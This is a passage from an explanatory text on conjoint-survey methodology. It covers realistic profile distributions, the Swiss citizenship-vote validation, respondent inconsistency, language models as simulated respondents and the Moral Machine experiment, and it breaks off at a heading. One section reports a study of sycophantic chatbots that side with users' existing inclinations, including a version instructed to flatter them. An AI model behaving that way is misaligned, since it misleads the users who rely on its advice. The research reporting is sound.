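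That check is weak because it removes so few candidates. Two of the issues had two possible positions and the other two had three, so the chance that a candidate contradicts the party on every issue is ½ × ½ × ⅓ × ⅓, or 1 in 36. The chance of taking the party's usual position on every issue is also 1 in 36, and removing the complete contrarians raises it only to 1 in 35. More than 97% of the remaining candidates still depart from their party on at least one issue, and the average effect comes almost entirely from them.

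Researchers often exclude impossible combinations, such as doctors without a college degree. This is sensible, but it only removes a few profiles and doesn't make the kinds that are common in reality appear more often in the experiment than rare ones.

### Using the members of a real Congress

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, estimated what the experiment would have found if its candidates had resembled the members of the 115th Congress (2017 to 2019). They use "target profile distribution" for the frequencies a study is meant to describe and "uniform distribution" for the usual equal frequencies.

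Ono and Burden had not chosen their levels with real data in mind, so building the target required proxies for some attributes. The *Supplementary Appendix for Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* uses a member's committee seats as a proxy for policy expertise and the margin in the last election as a proxy for the poll rating. It takes positions on abortion, defense and the deficit from the scorecards of conservative advocacy groups. There are no records of which members are honest or compassionate, so the personality traits stayed equally common.

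The table gives the effect of being female in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. "Republican" and "Democratic" describe the candidates, and the respondents are the same in every column.

| Office | Uniform profiles | Profiles like Republican members | Profiles like Democratic members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both offices | −1.25 (−2.36 to −0.19) | −2.20 (−3.30 to −1.10) | +2.64 (1.53 to 3.74) |
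| Congress | −0.09 (−1.71 to 1.48) | −1.98 (−3.54 to −0.42) | +5.69 (4.13 to 7.25) |
| President | −2.42 (−3.96 to −0.88) | Similar to uniform | Similar to uniform |

For congressional candidates, the near-zero average effect of being a woman appears to combine a penalty for women who resemble real Republicans with an advantage for women who resemble real Democrats. The advantage is about as large as the effect of experience in office.

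However, the intervals in the last two columns are narrower than the evidence warrants. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the original answers, treated it as the truth, and simulated experiments with realistic candidates. The intervals show how precise such an experiment would be if the model were right, but not the uncertainty about the model itself. When they instead adjusted the original data directly, the estimates for both offices together were −2.87 for Republican profiles (−6.39 to 0.63) and +2.84 for Democratic ones (−0.20 to 5.87). The signs match those in the table, but both intervals include zero. The original data include few realistic candidates, so the split between the parties is plausible but not firmly established.

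Counts of officeholders cannot show whether voters penalize only Republican women either. Saltzer and McGrath (2022) report that in 2019 women made up a larger share of Democratic officeholders, from local to national, than of Republican ones. We would expect this gap if voters penalized only Republican women, but also if fewer Republican women ran for office, as earlier studies had found.

Pooling many experiments would not help much either if most of them use unrealistic profiles. In *What Have We Learned About Gender From Candidate Choice Experiments?*, Schwarz and Coppock (2020) reanalyzed 67 experiments from around the world and found that women gained about 2 points on average. In the published version, Schwarz and Coppock (2022) warn that "the question experiments answer is not quite the question we care about", which is how a candidate's gender affects real elections.

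### Why the mix of profiles matters

The same thing can happen in a much smaller experiment about AI. Suppose researchers vary whether an AI agent acts without asking and whether its errors are rare or common. They find that acting without asking makes people 10 points more likely to choose the agent when errors are rare, perhaps because it saves them time, but 20 points less likely when errors are common.

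If the researchers make the two error levels equally common, the AMCE of acting without asking is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-20) = -5.$$

If 90% of the agents people can actually use rarely err, the AMCE weighted to match them is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = +7.$$

One headline would be that people want AI agents to ask first and the other that they don't, even though the respondents and all their answers are the same. More generally, if a share $q$ of agents rarely err, the AMCE is $30q-20$, which is positive when $q$ is more than two thirds.

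The number 30 in that formula is the interaction, the gap between the effect when errors are rare and the effect when they are common. Moving from equal weights to the real ones changes $q$ by 0.4, so the AMCE changes by 30 × 0.4 = 12 points. With no interaction, the 30 would be zero and the mix would not affect the AMCE. The presidential results hardly changed because the effect of being female depended little on a candidate's other attributes, even though the attributes of candidates resembling real members of Congress were just as far from uniformly distributed there.

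When a profile has many attributes, small interactions can add up. For Democratic profiles in congressional races, the direct adjustment raised the effect of being female from −0.09 to +6.17 points. Realistic defense positions accounted for about 1.6 points of the increase, and party itself for less than a fifth of it. Looking only at the experiment's Democratic candidates would therefore not have been enough to correct the estimate, because most of them did not hold Democratic positions.

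De la Cuesta and colleagues also reviewed 59 political science articles that used conjoint experiments. They found that 88% used uniform distributions for all attributes, and that fewer than 4% gave a reason in the main text for the distribution they used. In their 2014 article, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto had recommended the uniform distribution as a default unless there was a strong reason to choose another, but they had also asked researchers to justify their choice. The study of AI hiring systems described earlier also used uniform distributions.

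### How researchers can use realistic profiles

It is best to fix the problem before the survey, and De la Cuesta and colleagues propose three designs for doing so. They also propose a method for data that have already been collected.

| Approach | What the researcher does | What it requires | What it assumes about interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Draws whole profiles as often as they occur in the target | Frequency of every combination | Nothing |
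| Marginal design | Draws each attribute separately, at its real frequency | Frequency of each level | No interactions among three or more attributes |
| Mixed design | Makes the levels of one or two main attributes equally common and draws the rest from the target | Frequency of every combination of the other attributes | Nothing |
| Adjustment afterwards | Fits a model with all two-way interactions and averages its effects using the real frequencies | Frequency of each level | No interactions among three or more attributes |

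The joint design matches the target most closely, but it can leave little data on rare attributes. Only about 10% of the Republican members were women, so a researcher who copied that share would show respondents few women and learn little about the effect of being a woman. The mixed design makes half the candidates women and keeps everything else about them realistic, so it suits a researcher who cares mainly about one attribute.

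The marginal design needs much less information. A researcher may know how many AI agents often err and how many let users undo an action, but not how many do both. To see what the assumption about interactions rules out, suppose acting without asking gains 10 points unless errors are common and users also cannot undo them, in which case it loses 20. Suppose also that half of real agents often err and half lack an undo button, but that no company sells an agent with both flaws. Acting without asking then gains 10 points for every real agent. A researcher who draws the two attributes separately would give a quarter of the agents both flaws and estimate

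$$0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times (-20) = +2.5.$$

Researchers could solve the problem by drawing only those two attributes together, from real combinations. They can also test for three-way interactions. When de la Cuesta and colleagues added such interactions between sex, party and each of the four issues to their model, the results barely changed.

Adjusting the data afterwards is the only option for a finished survey, but it costs precision. A simple version counts some profiles more than others. If profile $i$ has weight $w_i$, the data are worth roughly

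$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted profiles. To turn a 50–50 split between rare and common errors into 90–10, the researcher gives the two kinds weights of 1.8 and 0.2, and 1,000 profiles are then worth about 610. With five independent attributes that each need the same correction, they are worth about 84.

Fitting a model that assumes the more complicated interactions are zero recovers some of that loss. De la Cuesta and colleagues recover a little more by merging levels with similar effects, such as ages 36, 44 and 52. They choose the mergers in one half of the data and estimate the effects in the other, so that the same chance patterns don't influence both steps. The women-candidates study had 49 levels, and its adjusted intervals were still wide.

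### Which AI systems should count

Political scientists can look up who sits in Congress. AI researchers have no comparable list of AI agents, and any list they made would soon be out of date. Suppose the share of agents that rarely err rises from 60% when a team designs its survey to 90% when the article appears. The correctly weighted AMCE of acting without asking would move from −2 to +7 points, even if respondents' preferences stayed the same.

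Even at a single moment, it is unclear whether to count products or users. If nine of ten products rarely err but the tenth, which has half of all users, errs more often, weighting by product gives +7 and weighting by user gives −5. A study of what people encounter should probably weight by user, while a study of what companies offer might weight by product.

Many AI surveys also ask about systems or rules that do not exist yet, so there are no frequencies to match. A rule may also change the frequencies. If a government banned agents that often err, the relevant AMCE of acting without asking would become +10, and an estimate based on the market before the ban would be wrong afterward.

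De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend that researchers without a natural target distribution try several theoretically interesting ones. They did this with a 2017 experiment by Peterson, which varied how much respondents learned about candidates. The advantage of belonging to the respondent's party was about 23 points smaller when each other attribute appeared 80% of the time than when each appeared 20%. The comparison shows how much the importance of party depends on what else voters know, and neither estimate is its true value.

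In the AI example, the equivalent would be to report that acting without asking helps on average if more than two thirds of agents rarely err. Readers could then apply the result to whatever market they think is relevant. A developer wouldn't need the average, because it can measure how often its own agent errs and use the effect for similar agents, as long as the survey included enough of them to estimate that effect.

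None of this corrects for an unrepresentative group of respondents, which is a separate problem.

### What respondents fill in for themselves

If a researcher left errors out of the table to avoid choosing an error rate, respondents would imagine rates of their own, just as they might assume that a chatbot that reports threats also stores every conversation. One person may suppose that a company would let only a very reliable agent act without asking, while another may take the same feature as a sign that the company is careless.

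*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) names the condition that this violates. Two versions of a description are information equivalent if they lead respondents to different beliefs about the feature under study but the same beliefs about the background. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because it can't control what the words suggest to people.

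In 2015 Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 3,080 Americans about a fictional country that was developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked about ten background features, such as where the country was and whether it traded with the United States. In the basic version, the word "democracy" shifted average beliefs about all ten. Respondents who read it were more likely to picture a country that was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Any difference between the groups in support for attacking the country could partly reflect those beliefs.

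Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country did not reduce the differences in their beliefs. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but rarely removed them. Beliefs about region, religion, race, wealth and oil still differed about as much as before. The conclusion about support for war held in this case, but a researcher could not have known in advance that it would.

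A conjoint experiment states more of the background, so it should reduce the problem without removing it. This weakens Ono and Burden's argument that the penalty they found for women running for president reflects a plain preference for men. Each profile listed only one of six personality traits, so five in six had no information about strong leadership, and respondents could still assume that the men had more of it.

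Adding rows leaves respondents less to guess, but it creates more combinations that they find hard to believe. Dafoe and colleagues call this the plausibility constraint. Their example is a Western European democracy that applies Sharia law in criminal trials. A researcher who adds rows to prevent guessing has more reason to draw profiles from realistic combinations.

Another approach is to show some respondents a piece of information and hide it from others. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) develops such a design to find out why an attribute has its effect. In Peterson's experiment, showing candidates' positions on abortion and spending accounted for about 18 of the 23 points by which the importance of party fell, which suggests that people had been using party to guess those positions. An AI researcher could hide the error rate from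 half the respondents and see whether their reaction to an agent acting without asking changes. However, the error rate may itself lead respondents to guess other things about the agent, which is similar to the problem the method is meant to investigate.

Whether such guesses are a problem depends on the research question. A company that wants to know how customers will react to the phrase "acts without asking" on its website should leave them in, because real customers will guess too. A developer deciding how the agent should behave needs to know what people think of the behavior itself. If people dislike an agent acting without asking only because they assume it often gets things wrong, requiring a reliable agent to ask permission for everything would be a poor way to meet their wishes.

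For the developer's question, Dafoe and colleagues' most successful method looks promising. They added a chance event to the story to explain why the feature varies. In their version of the nuclear scenario, a gunman shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and the country remains a democracy, and in the other he dies and the army takes over. Respondents had much less reason to infer that the two countries differed in other ways, and their background beliefs were far more similar across the two versions.

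Random assignment is easier to explain for AI, because software companies often run randomized trials. A survey could say that a company held a lottery to give half its users an agent that acts without asking and the other half a version that asks first. Respondents could not then treat the difference as a clue to the company's character. The survey should state the odds, because a lottery in an experiment about workplace childcare reduced the differences in beliefs but did not remove them, possibly because respondents guessed different odds. The results would apply most directly to agents that a company could plausibly release in both versions, and people might react differently to an agent that always acts without asking.

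## Whether survey choices match real ones: the Swiss citizenship votes

Even when the profiles are realistic, a survey choice has no practical consequences for the respondent. She can pick the AI agent that asks permission and never have to answer its questions. Researchers can rarely compare such choices with real ones because they seldom know exactly what information people had when making real decisions, but citizenship votes in Switzerland are an exception.

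### Five ways to ask about the same applicants

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided which foreign residents became citizens. Each voter received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, including age, sex, country of origin, education, language skills and degree of integration, and then voted yes or no by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto used these votes as a benchmark for survey experiments in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015). Because they knew what the leaflets contained, they could estimate how much each trait mattered to voters, provided voters knew little else about the applicants.

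Country of origin mattered far more than anything else. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points. Sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference.

In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens, randomly sampled from the voting-age population of the same municipalities. They analyzed the answers of those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in these referendums. Each respondent judged invented applicants on ten screens, which gave seven attributes per applicant in the same order as on the leaflets. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read about the applicants in a paragraph (a "vignette") or a table, and one at a time or in pairs. Most respondents could accept or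 reject each applicant, but one group saw pairs in a table and had to choose one applicant from each pair. The researchers later gave this forced-choice version to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

The table compares 21 attribute effects from each survey with those in the real votes. The correlation column shows how closely each survey's predictions of real applicants' chances of rejection matched predictions based on the votes.

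| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Pairs in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Pairs in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | Not possible |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
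| University sample, forced choice | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | Not possible |

The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflet, but it did worst on most measures in the main sample. None of its effects for country of origin was statistically distinguishable from zero. The likely reason is that respondents paid less attention. With single paragraphs, 72% of respondents accepted all their applicants, compared with 56% with pairs in a table, and accepting everyone pulls every estimated effect toward zero. Some of these respondents may have sincerely wanted to accept everyone, but that can't explain the difference between formats, because respondents were randomly assigned to them.

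The university sample did much worse. It showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, and 14 of its 21 effects differed significantly from those in the real votes. Its respondents saw the same table and answered the same question as the forced-choice group in the main sample, so the mismatch almost certainly came from who was surveyed.

Even the better formats were more reliable for large effects than for small ones. An average error of 2 points hardly matters for a 15-point penalty, but it is most of the 3-point effect of education. The forced choice, which many AI studies use, also overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. An analyst with only that survey could have concluded that length of residence mattered about as much as origin. By this standard, we could be fairly confident in the 26-point effect of asking first in the earlier chatbot example, but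 not in the 6-point effect of privacy.

The surveys were also poor at predicting how many applicants voters would reject, though they replicated the reasons for the votes much better. The best format implied a rejection rate of about 21%, but the real rate was 37%. Later researchers sometimes overlook this gap. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a 2025 study of Swiss support for climate aid, cites the validation as showing that conjoint experiments closely replicate the outcomes of popular votes.

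### Why AI questions are harder to validate

Hainmueller and colleagues consider this a difficult test because more than ten years separated the votes from the survey and people may hide prejudice from a researcher. In other respects the test was unusually favorable, because the respondents had done the real task themselves, with the same attributes, and the leaflet's information was short enough to copy into a survey.

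Few questions about AI have these advantages. Job applicants seldom choose the software that screens them, and no electorate has voted on a table of chatbot features. People who pick a chatbot may go by its name, its price or a few minutes of trying it, and many have never had to think about whether it should report a threat. The closest equivalent to the Swiss votes might be a chatbot's settings page. A company could survey users on whether its chatbot should ask before acting, then check which setting the same users choose.

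When researchers in Hungary followed the same people from a survey to a real decision, the match was weaker. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025), 1,000 people rated how likely they were to donate their social media data to research under various conditions. Nine months later, they were invited to take part in a real data donation study. Of the 769 still eligible, 62% consented and 21% donated. The correlation between stated willingness and donating was only 0.28. Attitudes predicted stated willingness better than demographic traits did, but the reverse was true for actual donation.

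Donating also took effort, because participants had to download files from Google and Facebook and upload them again. 24% of the sample dropped out at that step. The study is better evidence about which people act on their intentions than about attribute effects, because the terms of the real offer didn't vary. Still, it is a reason for caution in AI surveys about anything that takes effort, such as reviewing an agent's work before approving it.

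The gap between survey choices and real votes can be much larger. In *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, a 2020 meta-analysis, Incerti found that corruption reduced candidates' vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but had no effect in field experiments, which informed real voters. Part of the gap may arise because some voters in the field experiments never received the information. But it is also easy to condemn an invented politician, and respondents may want to look principled. Conjoint experiments make condemnation a little harder, because the corrupt candidate may be the one who shares the respondent's politics.

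Other comparisons fall in between. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared five field studies with four styles of imaginary scenario for each, and its title summarizes the result. In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, a 2026 conference paper, Möller and Petzold say that the results of validation studies vary widely. The Swiss result therefore shows that a conjoint experiment can recover real effects, but it doesn't show that a new experiment on another subject will do so.

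### How often people contradict themselves

Respondents also do not always repeat their own answers. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published conjoint experiments with new American respondents. After five tasks, they repeated the first task with the two columns swapped. Respondents chose the same profile only 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the experiment, while random choice would have given 50%. None of the 9,472 people across all their surveys reported noticing the repetition.

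To see how this affects an AMCE, suppose each respondent has a definite preference in every pair but reports the wrong one with probability $t$. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$A=(1-t)^2+t^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

With 75% agreement, $t$ is about 0.146, so roughly one answer in seven is wrong. If a share $p$ of people truly prefer a chatbot, the share who choose it in the survey is

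$$p(1-t)+(1-p)t = t+(1-2t)\,p.$$

The AMCE subtracts one such share from another. The first $t$ cancels, and

$$\text{observed AMCE}=(1-2t)\times\text{true AMCE}.$$

Here $1-2t$ is about 0.71, so random mistakes shrink every effect to 71% of its true size. When the researcher divides by 0.71 to correct for them, the 26-point effect of asking first becomes about 37 points and the 6-point effect of privacy becomes about 8.5. The order of the attributes stays the same. The margins of error grow by at least the same proportion as the effects, so the correction doesn't make a doubtful effect any more certain.

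When respondents contradict themselves, measured effects are smaller than the true ones, which matters if a researcher argues that an effect is too small to care about. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* tests whether the effects of some attributes change by less than 5 points as a hiring system's error rate rises from 10% to 30%. If its respondents contradicted themselves as often as those in the eight experiments, a change of 5 points in the data would correspond to a true change of about 7.

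The correction can also reverse comparisons between groups, because some people answer more consistently than others. Clayton and colleagues often found less consistency among younger, male and non-white respondents. Suppose asking first has an observed effect of 12 points among the young and 14 among the old, but the young give the same answer to a repeated question 68% of the time and the old 82%. The shrinking factors are 0.6 and 0.8, so the corrected effects are 20 points for the young and 17.5 for the old. In the eight experiments, the correction widened about 82% of such differences, narrowed 12% and reversed 5%. An earlier study had reported that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

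### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that mistakes are random and unrelated to what people prefer. If respondents hide a dislike of immigrants, their errors all go in one direction. They may also hide it both times they see the repeated task, and then their two answers match perfectly and the formula corrects nothing. Clayton and colleagues developed their method only for forced choices between two profiles, so it does not cover ratings or rankings.

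The assumption that everyone has a definite preference is a particular problem in surveys about AI. Suppose half the respondents know what they want from a chatbot and always choose it, while the other half answer at random. The first half give the same answer every time the task is repeated, and the others do so half the time, which again gives 75% agreement overall. If asking first has an effect of 40 points among the first half, the data will show 20, and the correction will raise this to 28. If the random answers come from people who have no preference, 20 was correct for the whole population. If they come from careless people who want the same things as everyone else, the true figure is 40. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by repeating the task, and the corrected figure is wrong in both.

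The Swiss forced-choice survey already closely matched the real penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, so dividing its estimates by 0.71 to correct for respondents' mistakes would make them too large. Voters may make mistakes on real ballots too, in which case the uncorrected estimates might better predict how people vote, while the corrected ones would better describe what they want. One match isn't enough to establish this, especially since a forced choice fixes the acceptance rate at 50% and real votes do not.

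### Inattention

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the contradictions. Clayton and colleagues had removed people who failed an attention check, and longer or more complicated tables made little difference to agreement. In a separate survey that repeated its questions after a week, people gave the same answer about 80% of the time on conjoint tasks and between 87% and 97% of the time on direct questions about party and policy. People may simply find it difficult to weigh several things at once.

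Earlier experiments on the length of the table were also reassuring. In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between Senate candidates or hotel rooms and randomly varied the number of extra rows in the table. They first tested which extra rows respondents saw as unrelated to the main attribute, because a related row, such as a candidate's ideology, could take over some of the effect of party. With many extra rows, careless answering increased only modestly and the main effects were generally stable. The AI hiring study cites this work and a companion study on the number of tasks to justify its six attributes and eight tasks.

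Most people have booked a hotel room, though, and fewer have thought about how hiring software should work. Respondents may also ignore some attributes even when the table is short. *External validity of inferred attribute non‐attendance* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which choices had only four attributes. Participants appeared to ignore two of them when the payoffs were hypothetical, but showed no sign of ignoring any when the payoffs were real.

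### Giving the respectable answer

A conjoint table may help people answer honestly because it lets them attribute a choice to a less sensitive attribute. Someone who rejects a Turkish applicant can tell herself, or the researcher, that the applicant's language skills were the reason. Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2021), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, tested this by comparing ordinary conjoint tasks with tasks in which the two profiles differed only on the sensitive attribute. A control condition accounted for the extra attention people pay to the only row that differs. In studies about environmental conservation and congressional candidates, the ordinary design appeared to reduce the bias by about two thirds of the AMCE (6 points if the AMCE were 9). Horiuchi and colleagues call the result exploratory because it changed somewhat with the statistical model.

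Respondents lose that cover when two chatbots differ in only one respect, as in the design suggested earlier for finding the majority's preference. This probably matters little when the difference is whether the chatbot asks first. It could matter more when the difference is whether the chatbot flatters its users, since few people would like to tell a researcher that they want flattery.

### What people choose after using a chatbot

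One way around this problem is to let people use a flattering chatbot without telling them that it is flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 Americans to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before some of the decisions, participants discussed the choice with a chatbot for a few minutes. One version imitated ordinary consumer chatbots. The other was instructed to make participants feel confident in whatever they were already inclined to do. The ordinary version was already sycophantic, meaning it tended to side with the user. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's first inclination, compared with 77% for the other version.

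After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. The researchers carried out one such choice for a random 1% of participants, so each answer had a small chance of real consequences. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 points less likely to want it again. The last difference is weak evidence (p < 0.10), but it agrees with the ratings. The same measure detected a clearer preference for the newer of the two underlying models, which participants were 5.6 points more likely to want.

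This is evidence against the idea that people want ever more flattery, at least after a few minutes of help with a paid task. The experiment had no version less sycophantic than ordinary chatbots, so it does not show whether people want less flattery than those chatbots provide. A person who talks to a chatbot about a divorce every night for a month might also choose differently.

In the experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot also brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together, while the more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction. Participants could tell whether a conversation was pleasant or useful, but could not easily judge what they would have decided without it. Even a real choice between chatbots therefore leaves out some of what a developer would want to know.

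### Instructions or examples

Another alternative to surveys is to ask people to describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover. In the paper's experiment, participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose lotteries for them, with bonuses at stake. They then made 13 new choices, which the researchers used to test two agents, one given only the earlier choices and the other only the instructions.

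Among the 267 people in the analysis, the agent given the person's past choices matched 74% of the new decisions, compared with 71% for the agent given the instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. Two past choices from the harder questions were enough for an agent to do as well as it did with the instructions.

People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When an AI model wrote instructions based on a participant's earlier choices, the agent that followed them matched 73% of that participant's new decisions, about as many as the agent that saw the choices directly. Participants also had little idea which method suited them. Among participants for whom one agent did better, 56% picked that agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

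This supports the basic idea of a conjoint experiment, that choices can reveal preferences people struggle to describe. The comparison favored choices somewhat, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Someone who never wants an agent to spend more than $200 without permission can say so in one sentence, while an agent might need dozens of examples to learn that limit. The agent also acted for the same person whose choices guided it, so the result doesn't show that one person's agent should follow the average choices of others.

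### Language models as respondents

Some researchers hope to save money by having language models answer surveys in place of people. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this on six published conjoint studies, including the one about women candidates. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic traits of a real one and, where records allowed, the same pairs of profiles. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and avoided the most advanced ones partly because of cost.

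The models often got the direction of an effect right but were much worse at its size. Their typical error was frequently more than 5 points, which is as large as the median AMCE in a review of 15 well-known conjoint experiments. For a study of international climate agreements, they reproduced the directions very well but missed the sizes badly. The models did worse on differences between subgroups. Switching models also changed the estimates by more than sampling error would explain. The published results may have been in the models' training data, which would have given them an unfair advantage.

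In every experiment, all five models passed a test that compares how often each level appears in the profiles people chose and in those the models chose. But this test is very easy to pass. In the chatbot example, 63% of the chosen chatbots ask first and 37% don't. A simulated sample with exactly the opposite taste would reverse those percentages and still pass, because the distance between the two is about 0.19 on the measure that Hung and colleagues used, and anything below 0.3 counts as a match. A second test, which correlates these frequencies across all levels, is also easier to pass than it looks, because a level of a ten-level attribute appears in roughly a tenth of the chosen profiles and a level of a two-level attribute in roughly half, almost regardless of what anyone prefers.

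No model passed the test for individual choices, which roughly required it to predict 70% of a person's answers, but that threshold was hard to reach. When Clayton and colleagues reran these same experiments, people repeated their own answers only 73% to 81% of the time, so even a perfect imitation of a respondent, mistakes included, would have passed only narrowly.

Stronger models may do better, but for now Hung and colleagues recommend simulated respondents mainly for exploratory work, such as testing a survey before paying people to take it. Their results are also a reason to be careful about scoring an AI system by how closely its average answers match human ones, since a model can come close on the averages and still be wrong about how much people care and which people disagree.

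## The Moral Machine and its volunteers

Volunteers, like simulated respondents, are a cheap source of answers. In June 2016, researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 39.61 million of these choices, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. An experiment of this size can measure small effects precisely, but everyone in it had chosen to take part.

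### Thirteen crashes per session

In each dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers and cannot answer "neither".

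A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six contrasts, two dilemmas each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large, and high or low social status. In every dilemma the computer also randomizes which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is riding in the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine contrasts and about 26 million possible dilemmas. In the thirteenth dilemma the characters are completely random.

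The six contrasts about characters have no ties in this design. In an age dilemma, for example, younger characters always face older ones. An effect can therefore reach 100 percentage points, while the limit for a two-level attribute in the chatbot task is 50. Awad and colleagues expect that adding ties, and giving them equal weight, would halve most of these effects. So an effect of 49 points in the Moral Machine is comparable to about 25 points in an ordinary conjoint experiment.

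The Moral Machine also rarely tests the six contrasts against each other. In an age dilemma, both groups have the same number of characters and the same mix of sexes. Even if number has a larger effect than age, we can't conclude that people would spare three pensioners over one child, because only the thirteenth dilemma can include such a choice.

### What the participants chose

From the strongest preference to the weakest, participants spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, people crossing legally over jaywalkers, executives over homeless people, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. They also had a slight preference, of 6 points, for the car to stay on course. In the random dilemmas, participants spared a girl who was alone on her side 15 points more often than a lone adult man or woman. They spared a lone criminal less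 often than a lone dog, and a lone cat 16 points less often than a lone adult.

The effect of age was 49 points. Because the young always faced the old, participants must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%. It is unlikely that most participants leaned the other way, though that can happen with an average, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe. No individual's effect can exceed 100 points, so if everyone made equally many choices, at least 49% of participants must have favored the young. The true share was almost certainly higher, since few people would choose the younger group every time.

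The usual checks found no serious problems. Effects were similar at all 13 positions in the session and on both sides of the screen. They were larger among people who opened a written description of the characters, perhaps because the icons were hard to read or because those people paid more attention.

The mix of dilemmas is harder to defend as realistic, because nobody knows how often cars face such choices or who is usually in the road. The website also presented every character's identity and death as certain, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is technologically unrealistic.

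### Countries, and the German rules

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 participants. They standardized the nine effects, which expresses each country's result relative to the others, and then grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Countries | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Closer to the average on most contrasts |
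| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and others | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and high status, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

Standardizing makes the clusters look further apart than they are. The effect of age ranged from roughly 40 to 60 points across countries, so respondents in every country favored the young, though to different degrees. The estimates for the smallest countries are also noisy. If 101 people each complete one session, they face 202 age dilemmas, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, an interval as wide as the whole range between countries.

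Differences between countries also followed known cultural and economic differences. Participants in countries culturally further from the United States gave answers further from the American ones (a correlation of 0.49), and participants in more unequal countries favored high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues see this as a sign that the data are reliable even though participants selected themselves. The correlations do suggest that the answers contain information about culture. But if the volunteers in every country differed from their compatriots in the same way, all the national estimates would be wrong by a similar amount and the correlations would remain.

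The researchers compared their results with the only official guidelines of the time, from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The commission's seventh rule puts human life above animal life, and participants agreed. The ninth rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, which participants strongly favored. It also forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age or gender, which conflicts with participants' strong preference for sparing the young and their weaker preferences for sparing women, the fit and people of high status.

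Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who give children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a strong backlash when a self-driving car killed a child in such a dilemma, but they did not conclude that Germany should change its rule. The backlash is a prediction about how people would react to a real crash, which the experiment did not test. The team later wrote in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that crowdsourced ethics should have a "modest yet valuable" role in policy. Other researchers have since compared language models against the experiment's estimates, including Ng and Kasneci (2026) in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*.

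### Who took part

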